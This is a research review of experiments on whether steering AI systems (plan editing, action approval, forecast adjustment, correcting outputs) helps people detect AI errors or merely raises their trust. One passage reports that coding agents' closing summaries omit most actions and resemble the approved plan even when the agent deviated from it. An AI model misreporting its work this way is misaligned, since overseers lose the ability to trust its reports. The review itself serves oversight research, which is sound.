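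Both groups could edit and run the code, so the experiment tests the effect of a better view of the program more than the effect of steering. A better view can also help people steer, because a live display immediately shows what an edit has changed. Such a display might have helped the analysts whose AI ignored some of their edits.

An automatic display may also help because people tend to look at the data only once they are suspicious. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional analysts, who first checked what the AI had done and then, once something looked wrong, considered whether the results made sense. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports that biologists comfortable with code read it directly, while others preferred plain-language explanations or went back to the original data.

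Pointing people towards doubtful code may not be enough. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* also cites a study in which highlighting the parts of the code where the model's confidence was lowest did not change programmers' behavior. Highlights did help in the shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, but those highlights marked a number that people could easily ask about again.

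### How well people understand code made with AI

All of these tools ran on models that are now old. LEAP used a model from 2022, the faulty programs in the TiCoder experiment came from GPT-3.5, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo. Current models make far fewer simple mistakes, and programmers often give them whole tasks instead of asking for one function. Two experiments from 2026 examine how this affects people's understanding of their own code, which they need to notice errors in it.

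In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edited their files directly, and they could review each edit and accept or reject it. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves.

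Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than students without it, but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. Being able to reject edits did not prevent this, and students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. When all the students later had to extend their programs without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started with better code. The experiment didn't measure how many errors either group could find.

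*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) did measure this in an experiment. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java program on their own and another with help from a chatbot, Qwen3-32B. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then secretly introduced errors into the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants also looked for errors in a third program they had never seen.

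| | Self-written code | Code made with AI | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors they put down to memory of the original | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants missed 28 of the 140 errors in the code they had made with AI, compared with 16 of 140 in the code they had written themselves. Oertel and colleagues tested a measure that combines speed with the number of errors found, and the difference was narrowly significant (p = .043). The AI saved people about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only about 30 seconds longer looking for errors, but the extra time didn't make up for their weaker understanding of the code.

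Participants were looking for errors planted in a program that had previously worked, so remembering the original helped them a great deal. Someone reviewing new AI output has no correct original to remember, and in that respect is more like someone reading unfamiliar code. The experiment may therefore underestimate how many of an AI's own errors people would miss.

Some people noticed the difference. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both programs, 12 said they understood their own code better, three said the opposite and 18 gave both the same rating. This did not obviously lead them to check the AI code more. Screen recordings showed that 25 people ran the supplied tests on their own code and 27 on the code they had made with AI. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

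People who copied more of the chatbot's code into their final program, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, later took longer to find each error. Writing their own prompts and adapting the code may have given the others a better understanding. However, people chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in motivation or in other ways. Oertel and colleagues cite a smaller study of 15 people, by Qiao and colleagues, that found a similar pattern. GitHub Copilot did not improve understanding on average, but people who often stopped to verify its work understood the code better.

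## Can people catch an AI agent's mistakes by editing its plan or stepping in?

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and may spend money, send emails or delete files before anyone reviews the result. People therefore need ways to steer them before they finish. Most available controls work at one of four moments.

| Control | When people use it | Errors it can expose | Errors it tends to miss |
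|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or edit the plan | Before the agent starts | Misunderstood requests, missing steps | Unstated assumptions, mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| Approve single actions | Just before a risky action | Wrong payments, recipients or deletions | Mistakes in searching, reading and calculating |
| Pause or take over | While the agent works | Visible wrong turns | Anything that happens while nobody is watching |
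| Rewind and restart | After the agent has finished a step | Which earlier step caused a bad result | Errors nobody suspects |

Action approval only works if the interface asks for it at the right times. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Microsoft research prototype decides when to ask. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. File uploads always need approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides case by case for clicks.

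Rewinding an agent requires saved copies of its state. AGDebugger, a tool for debugging groups of agents, saves one before every message the agents exchange. A developer can go back to any message, edit it and restart from there (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025), but rewinding can't undo outside actions such as sending an email.

### Following one wrong assumption

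In one test of Magentic-UI, people asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. One participant found that the agent had assumed they did not live in Washington state. Suppose, with invented prices, that day tickets cost the family $105 per visit, or $80 for state residents, and that annual passes cost $250. The agent would report a saving of 4 × 105 − 250 = $170, but a resident family would save 4 × 80 − 250 = $70.

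The plan might be to look up both prices and calculate the difference. Nothing in that plan is wrong, so approving it would not reveal the assumption. Users could add "use resident prices", but only if they already knew that residents pay less. An interface that listed the agent's assumptions, like the ones for data analysts, would give them a better chance of catching the mistake.

Action approval would not help either, because looking up a price is harmless and needs no permission. If the agent went on to buy the passes, the approval prompt would show the correct price, $250.

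Someone watching the browser could see the agent pick the non-resident price, then pause it and take over. But the mistake is visible only briefly, and many people who tried Magentic-UI said they would rather do something else while it ran.

A user who rewound and reran the search with resident prices would see the answer change from $170 to $70, and could realize that it depends on where the family lives. But they would first have to suspect the price. Several participants asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun from there, especially for errors that happened while they weren't watching.

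### Editing plans and supervising actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested control over an agent's plan and control over its execution separately. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Some participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. Some could approve each action, give feedback on it or replace it with their own. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent's original plan was flawed for three of the tasks and correct for the other three.

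| Task (original plan) | Neither control | Edit plan | Supervise actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card (flawed) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair (flawed) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms (correct) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan (correct) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
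| **Average correct results** | **54%** | **47%** | **53%** | **56%** |

Neither editing the plan nor supervising the agent's actions improved results consistently, but each helped with errors it let people fix. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction unless someone split the step. People who could only supervise actions had no way to add the missing transaction. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. Supervising actions significantly improved results, while editing the plan did not help.

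#### Making a good plan worse

The three correct plans all started with the top quality score of 5. After people had the chance to edit them, the plans' average scores were between 4.3 and 4.8. The scores could only go down, but editing also did harm in the alarm task, where significantly fewer people got the right result if they could edit the plan. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, perhaps partly because seeing the editing buttons made them think the plans needed work.

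Of 717 attempts with a top-rated plan, 235 still went wrong, mostly because the agent entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current agents are much more reliable than GPT-3.5-turbo, but a person approving a plan still cannot catch mistakes the agent makes later while carrying it out.

#### Trusting a bad plan

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Participants who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the correct ones. If distrusting a plan counts as flagging it, they could not tell flawed plans from correct ones (a d′ of about zero).

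That is probably too harsh, because the credit card plan counted as flawed even though the agent usually completed the task, and the Japan plan counted as correct even though the agent usually failed. The currency plan is a fairer test because it always failed unless someone edited it. Only 11% of people who could neither edit the plan nor step in distrusted it.

After seeing what the agent did, 48% of the same group distrusted the result. The missing transaction was apparently much easier to notice in the result than in the plan, but by then nobody could go back and fix the plan, which is a good argument for letting people do so. But seeing the result was not always enough, since at least 60% of the people with neither control who got the wrong trip to Japan trusted it.

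Overall, neither control significantly changed people's trust in the agent or how well that trust matched the quality of its work. People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and people who supervised actions were less confident in the execution. Both controls also made the work more demanding. This experiment doesn't support the worry that control makes people overconfident in the agent, or show that control makes them better at judging its work.

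### What users liked and what they caught

Studies of more elaborate agent interfaces have mostly asked whether people like them. Few have measured errors, and those that did had few participants.

| Interface | What participants reported | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI (12 people) | Usability score of 74.6 out of 100 | 16 of 31 completed attempts had a wrong result |
| Cocoa (16 people) | Easier to steer than a chatbot (4 against 3 out of 5) | No measure of error detection |
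| AGDebugger, finding errors (6 people) | Five preferred it to a version without rewinding | Equally good descriptions of errors with both versions |
| AGDebugger, fixing errors (8 people) | Rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5 | Two got the agents to the right answer |

The error count for Magentic-UI comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which appears to analyse the same sessions as the usability study. People could edit plans, take over the browser and approve actions, but they still got ten of twelve answers to the aquarium question wrong. In another task, one participant's order included garlic puffs and fries when it should have been just a pizza. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

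Participants may have noticed the errors in some of the 16 wrong results. One participant noticed a mistake but considered the result good enough. The study also had no group without the controls, so it cannot show whether the controls helped.

Mozannar and colleagues found that an agent completed 30.3% of a set of test questions alone and 51.9% with help from a language model playing the user. The simulated user had notes on how to solve each question, and it helped when the agent asked or failed to give an answer. The test therefore shows that good help is useful, but it doesn't show whether people notice when an agent needs help.

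Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. People who missed an error with the new interface were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

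*Cocoa* (2024) describes an agent for academic research whose users can edit both its plan and the results of each step. Researchers who tried it on their own projects edited 28 of 86 steps. They spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% when they used a chatbot. The lower share could mean they steered the agent more efficiently or checked less carefully, and we can't tell which without known errors.

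The people who looked for errors with AGDebugger already knew that the agents had failed and what the right answer was, so they only had to find where the agents went wrong. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, which left little time for rewinding to help.

In the second part of the study, eight other people received a list of the errors and tried to steer the agents to the right answer. The two who succeeded both edited messages near the start. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, because agents can behave differently each time they run. If an agent would succeed on 30% of reruns anyway, one success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped. Three successes in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time (0.3³), so it makes sense to run the same edit several times.

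### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands without really reviewing them.

People may well catch an agent's mistakes by editing its plan or stepping in, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they do. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and ten of the requests are dangerous. One reviewer rejects all ten and 20 harmless requests. Another rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all the dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second has a rate of zero.

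The figure also excludes commands that people have allowed the agent to run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Anthropic came closer to measuring detection in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers it hired. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

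The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic was also defending its decision to replace most approval prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the check. Willison, a software developer and blogger, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11%.

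People seem to look harder at plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. Plans are easier to understand than strings of commands, and there are fewer plans to read. But people can reject a plan without finding an error. Magentic-UI's users, for example, often edited plans to suit their own preferences.

#### Interruptions and corrections

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but step in more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. However, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context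 or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners watch an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, the task's complexity, their trust in the agent and the time they have. Several did not always read the agent's reasoning closely. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers also try to prevent errors by setting limits in advance and planning with the agent. Some, however, treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

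Users often correct coding agents in recorded real sessions. In the coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (2026), the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent's work in detail. In the 20,574 sessions covered by *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), most of the problems that were visibly resolved needed an explicit correction from the user. But these records can't show how many errors users missed, because people only correct what they notice.

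Users who rely on an agent's closing summary will not see most of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with logs of the agents' actions in several thousand sessions. The summaries mentioned only about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions were probably routine. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Someone who approved the plan and then read the summary could easily conclude that the agent had done what was agreed.

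Checking the work directly helps only if people choose the right check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. The number of defects they caught varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same.

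## Does being able to steer an AI make people trust it more?

Being able to steer an AI can make people more willing to use it, but it can also lower their opinion of it. Pathologists trusted an image search more when they could refine it, and data analysts felt more in control when they could edit an AI's assumptions. But people who could edit an agent's plan were less confident in the plan. Whether trust rises or falls seems to depend partly on what people use the control for, and a change in trust doesn't reliably indicate how many errors they catch.

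### Adjusting a forecast

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test. They had nine pieces of information about each student and earned more for better predictions. A statistical model used the same information, and the researchers told everyone that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. Everyone else had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own, and some were allowed to change the model's forecasts more than others. A second experiment,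 with 816 people, varied how large the changes could be.

| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing | 32% |
| Experiment 1: change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% |
| Experiment 1: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Experiment 2: nothing | 47% |
| Experiment 2: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Experiment 2: adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
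| Experiment 2: adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Even if someone moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 to about 15.5. People chose the model almost as often with a two-percentile limit on adjustments as with a ten-percentile limit, and under the smaller limit they moved its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily a lot.

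People can choose a model more often without trusting it more. In these two experiments, people's confidence in the model did not differ notably between the groups. In another experiment, the option to make small adjustments made people more willing to use both the algorithm's forecasts (69%, up from 46%) and those of a previous participant (41%, up from 21%). The two increases were about the same size, so people may simply be more willing to commit to any advice they can still change.

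#### Why more use is not better judgement

People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, but mainly because more of them used it. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by 24 percentiles on average and the model's by 18, which is close to what the researchers found in a third experiment. If 32% of people use the model, the average error is:

0.32 × 18 + 0.68 × 24 ≈ 22.1

If 75% use it, the average error is:

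0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 24 = 19.5

Accuracy improves even though nobody has corrected a forecast. If the model were worse than the people, with an average error of 30, the same increase in use would raise the overall error from about 25.9 to 28.5. But people might not accept a model that bad, and Dietvorst and colleagues did not test one.

The third experiment better shows what the adjustments achieved. Half of the 818 participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while the rest could adjust them freely or by up to ten percentiles. Forecasts were significantly less accurate with free adjustment than with none, and limited adjustment made no clear difference. If people had been good at recognising the model's worst forecasts, their changes should have reduced the error.

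People who could adjust the model still came away with a better opinion of it. They were more satisfied with the process and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it. But part of the difference may be because the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not found out how inaccurate those would be.

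Adjustments may work better when people know something the model doesn't. Here, both had the same nine pieces of information.

### Settings that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online experiment to study settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results did not match their expectations, users often took responsibility themselves. Someone reviewing an AI's work might likewise blame their own settings for an odd result and never suspect the system.

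A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 people in the United States browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical-looking slider that showed a different random batch of posts at each setting. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, with a 96% probability that it was below 0.45.

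Hsu and colleagues considered four reasons why a fake control might please people:

- They expect it to improve the feed, and so believe that it has.
- They enjoy clicking on things.
- They like having the option, even if they don't use it.
- A shuffled feed is more interesting.

Only the first had much support. People who used a slider were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control, but only 28% of those given a fake slider used it. The estimated chance of feeling in control was 12% for people who used it and 8% for those who didn't, but people chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, who were more likely to use the controls, also found only a small effect.

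Satisfaction with a feed differs from trust in an answer, and it is hard to say what would make a feed wrong. But Hsu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people thought an "emotion meter" for their writing was accurate, even though its readings were random.

### Asking "what if?" about a loan

The clearest evidence that an interactive interface can increase overreliance comes from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), which shares two authors with *Plan-Then-Execute* (XAI means explainable AI). In the study, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided on their own whether an applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI correctly assessed seven of the ten applicants, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 60% of the time.

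One group saw only the recommendation. The other four could also explore the reasons for it, using one of these interfaces:

- a dashboard with a tab for each type of explanation;
- a chat in which people picked questions from menus;
- a similar chat that directed people to the factors behind their own first decision;
- a chat run by a language model, GPT-4, in which people could type any question.

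All four interfaces let people change an applicant's details and see what the AI would then recommend. The experiment therefore compares different ways of steering, but no group saw the same explanations without being able to steer.

| | Recommendation only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Chat about own reasons | Language model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
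| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |
| Implied detection rate | 30% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| Implied false alarm rate | 24% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 13% |

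People with any of the four interfaces were significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Those with the language model did significantly worse than those with the dashboard, but He and colleagues added the language model group as a follow-up, so that comparison is weaker than the others. Final accuracy did not differ significantly, because people also accepted more of the AI's good recommendations.

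The last two rows follow from the first two, given that 30% of the recommendations were wrong.

People who saw only the AI's recommendation could barely tell good advice from bad (d′ of about 0.2), and none of the interfaces clearly improved on that. With the interfaces, the criterion, c, rose from about 0.6 to between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning that people needed more evidence before rejecting the AI's advice. They also spent up to three times as long on the study.

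Reported trust was a poor guide to how much wrong advice people accepted. People with the dashboard or either of the simpler chats found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its recommendations. But the groups did not differ significantly in their general trust, their view of the AI's reliability, or their confidence in their decisions. People with the language model accepted the most wrong advice but reported slightly less trust than people with the other three interfaces.

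#### Did people only think they understood?

He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated the AI because the explanations seemed so plausible. This would be an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that you understand something better than you do.

Some of the results fit the idea that explanations give people an illusion of understanding. People who felt that the explanations had helped them understand the important factors were less likely to stand by a right answer when the AI was wrong (a correlation of −0.29), and they were not noticeably more accurate overall (0.05). But people who scored higher on an objective measure of understanding were also less likely to stand by a right answer (−0.30), even though they were more accurate overall (0.33). If the illusion were the only problem, real understanding should have protected people from giving up right answers.

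However, the objective measure has a flaw. It compares the three factors that people said most influenced their own decision with the factors that most influenced the AI, so someone who adopts the AI's reasons will score well even without understanding how it works. A better test would ask people to rate their understanding and then predict what the AI will recommend for new applicants. People with an illusion of understanding would give high ratings but make poor predictions.

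The language model group scored significantly worse than the others on the objective measure. They did not rate the explanations as significantly clearer, more complete or more useful, so there is no sign that they felt they understood more.

Their overreliance may have a simpler cause. The language model turned each explanation into fluent prose, and when some people asked it directly whether the applicant was creditworthy, its reply may have felt like a second opinion.

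This group also asked "what if?" more often than people with the other chats. Users can learn how the AI behaves by asking this, but not whether it is right. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting a loan applicant, then recommends approval when the user adds a credit history. The user learns that the AI gives weight to credit history, which sounds sensible, but the applicant might have repaid the loan even without one.

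The problem has persisted since GPT-4, which is now an old model. In the 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read an AI's explanation of an answer also became much more reluctant to flag errors.

### Correcting an AI's mistakes

Asking people to fix an AI's errors can lower their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people checked 90 images in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 of the images.

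One group deleted the system's wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 images. The other group only said whether the boxes were right. People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that making corrections lowered people's trust in the system whether or not its accuracy improved. For some participants, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, while for others it stayed at 80% or fell. The researchers had expected trust to rise if the system seemed to learn, and people did notice when it improved.

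The researchers' explanation is that correcting errors draws attention to them. Suppose a correct image takes 3 seconds to check and an incorrect one takes 15 seconds to fix. In 100 images with 20 errors, people spend 240 seconds on the correct images and 300 on the incorrect ones. Only a fifth of the images have errors, but they take up more than half of the time, so people may remember errors as more common than they were.

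The corrections lowered trust, but this does not mean that people who made them noticed more errors. Faces are easy to check, and nearly everyone could already recognise most of the mistakes. The researchers excluded only 4 of the original 157 participants for judging fewer than three quarters of either the right or the wrong images correctly.

#### A weaker effect in the larger study

In the original experiment, people who made corrections also believed that the system would learn from them, so either the correcting or the belief could have affected their trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, by the same researchers, tested the two separately. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Some of the 107 people corrected the boxes, and others only judged them. Within each group, only some expected the system to learn.

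Expecting the system to learn made no significant difference. People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower. The abstract reports lower trust and perceived accuracy, which overstates these results. Two of the four groups were participants from the 2020 study, so this test is not fully independent.

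Two further experiments used text, with 144 online workers in one and 94 computer science students in the other. An AI decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. Some people only reviewed its work, some corrected its classifications, and some also chose which words it should have relied on. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. People in every group came to think the AI was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

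The researchers think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback was. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting it feels like repairing a faulty system. People can disagree about which words best identify a history book, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the AI to think as you do.

This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. The text task also came with explanations, and its mistakes may have been less obvious. The classification itself was no more subjective than finding a face, and people who only corrected classifications did not lose trust either.

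### Changing the training data

People can also steer an AI by changing the data it learns from. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers ten minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes. Half did this by hand, choosing which variables to include and setting limits on their values. The other half chose from corrections the software proposed. Both groups could retrain the model as often as they liked and see how its accuracy changed.

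| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| People who improved the model's accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Share of attempts that improved it | 71% | 51% |
| Change in trust | Not significant (p = .79) | Not significant (p = .40) |
| Gain in objective understanding | Significant (p = .019) | Not significant (p = .093) |

Changes in trust did not differ between the groups (p = .896). People who ended up with more accurate models also did not trust them significantly more.

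Working by hand may have helped people understand the model, and one participant said it did. The test of understanding asked people to identify what drove the system and predict how it would respond to changes, which is a more convincing measure than the one in the loan experiment. But the two groups' gains did not differ significantly (p = .68), so the study does not show that manual control teaches people more than automated control.

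Nobody had to judge individual predictions, so the study can't show whether better understanding would help people catch errors. Some participants became more sceptical when their changes made the model worse. Others based their trust on a data quality score in the interface, and one said that a higher score gave them "more confidence to trust the predictions". Relying on the score makes sense if it measures quality well, but participants had no easy way to check whether it did.

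### Improving an answer or marking a wrong one

Across these studies, people's attitudes to the AI tend to improve when they use a control to get a better result and worsen when their job is to mark its mistakes.

| What people did | Main purpose | What they saw in response | Attitude to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined an image search | Better result | New matches | More trust |
| Adjusted a forecast | Better result | The forecast they chose | Higher opinion of the model |
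| Moved a fake slider | Better result | Different posts | Slightly more satisfied with the feed |
| Retrained a model | Better result | New accuracy figure | No clear change in trust |
| Corrected boxes around faces | Mark errors | Nothing until the next round | Less trust in 2020, unclear in 2026 |

The retrained model is a partial exception, perhaps because people could see from its accuracy figure when a change had failed. Someone who adjusts a forecast sees the number they wanted immediately, but doesn't learn until later whether the change made the forecast more accurate.

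Seeing the AI respond to their input probably affects people's trust as well, but the evidence for this is weaker. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams which found that people trust a leader more when the leader considers their input and less when the leader ignores it. Users of AI can also become frustrated when their feedback seems to change nothing. Yet people who corrected the boxes a system drew around faces trusted it less even when it appeared to improve, whether or not they expected it to learn. An immediate change to the current case may affect trust more than a promise of better results later.

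No study here varied only the purpose of a control. Researchers could give everyone the same edit button, ask half to improve the AI's answers and half to mark its errors, and vary whether the AI responds immediately. If they also planted errors, they could test whether people who trusted the AI less were better at finding them.

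## When does steering reveal an error, and when does it hide one?

Steering an AI doesn't always help people spot its mistakes, even when they know how such systems work. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people, mostly master's and PhD students in machine learning, to judge whether an AI had identified birds correctly.

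The AI finds the 50 training photos that look most like the new photo. It then divides the new photo into a grid of 49 squares and compares them with the matching squares in those 50 photos. Participants saw the species the AI chose and five example photos, with the best-matching squares marked.

In some sessions, participants could also choose which squares the AI should use and see its new answer. In one example, the AI mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only squares showing the body. It answered "cardinal" when the beak was included. Participants still had to accept or reject the AI's original answer, so the experiment measured error detection, not repair.

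The AI was wrong about 300 of the 600 photos. Nguyen and colleagues do not report sensitivity (d′) or the criterion (c), so the last two rows give the values implied by the averages.

| | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 560 | 840 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| Right answers accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Implied d′ | 1.30 | 1.35 |
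| Implied c | 0.39 | 0.44 |

People with the control used it about twice per photo, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without it (p = .749). A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on the detection rate runs from 9 percentage points worse to 8 points better. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats sessions by the same person as independent. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

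Results with the control depended on whether the AI's answer changed.

| After steering | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gave the same answer | 90.80% | 52.55% |
| The AI gave a different answer | 75.21% | 62.11% to 65.43% |

The lower figure in the last cell is for photos where the new answers were also wrong, and the higher one is for photos where the AI eventually got the species right. When the answer changed, people were more likely to reject the original, whether it was right or wrong. But steering may not have caused the whole difference, because the photos where the AI changed its answer may also have been harder for people.

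Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the control did not help more. Most of the birds were in the centre of the photo and easy to see, so the AI was usually already using sensible squares. And for some photos, no choice of squares could produce the right answer, because the AI cannot name a species that is not among the 50 similar photos. One user steered the AI through four species of sparrow, and none of them was correct.

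### What a surviving answer proves

An answer that survives steering is usually a little more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how often right and wrong answers survive:

odds of error after surviving = odds of error before × P(survives | wrong) ÷ P(survives | right)

P(survives | wrong) is the chance that a wrong answer stays the same after steering, and P(survives | right) is the chance that a right answer does. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and 70% of its wrong answers and 95% of its right ones survive.

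| | Survive | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (20) | 14 | 6 |
| Right answers (80) | 76 | 4 |

Of the 90 answers that don't change, 14 (15.6%) are wrong. Of the ten that change, six (60%) are wrong. For the unchanged answers, the formula gives odds of 0.25 × 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.184, which is the same 15.6% probability.

A change is therefore a serious warning, but survival lowers the risk of error only from 20% to 15.6%. A reviewer who treated survival as proof of correctness would accept 14 of the 20 errors.

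The result also depends on what the reviewer changes. These invented examples all start with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time.

| Type of steering | Wrong answers that survive | Right answers that survive | Risk of error if the answer survives | Risk of error if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test | 70% | 95% | 15.6% | 60% |
| Strong test | 20% | 95% | 5% | 80% |
| Disruptive change | 20% | 30% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

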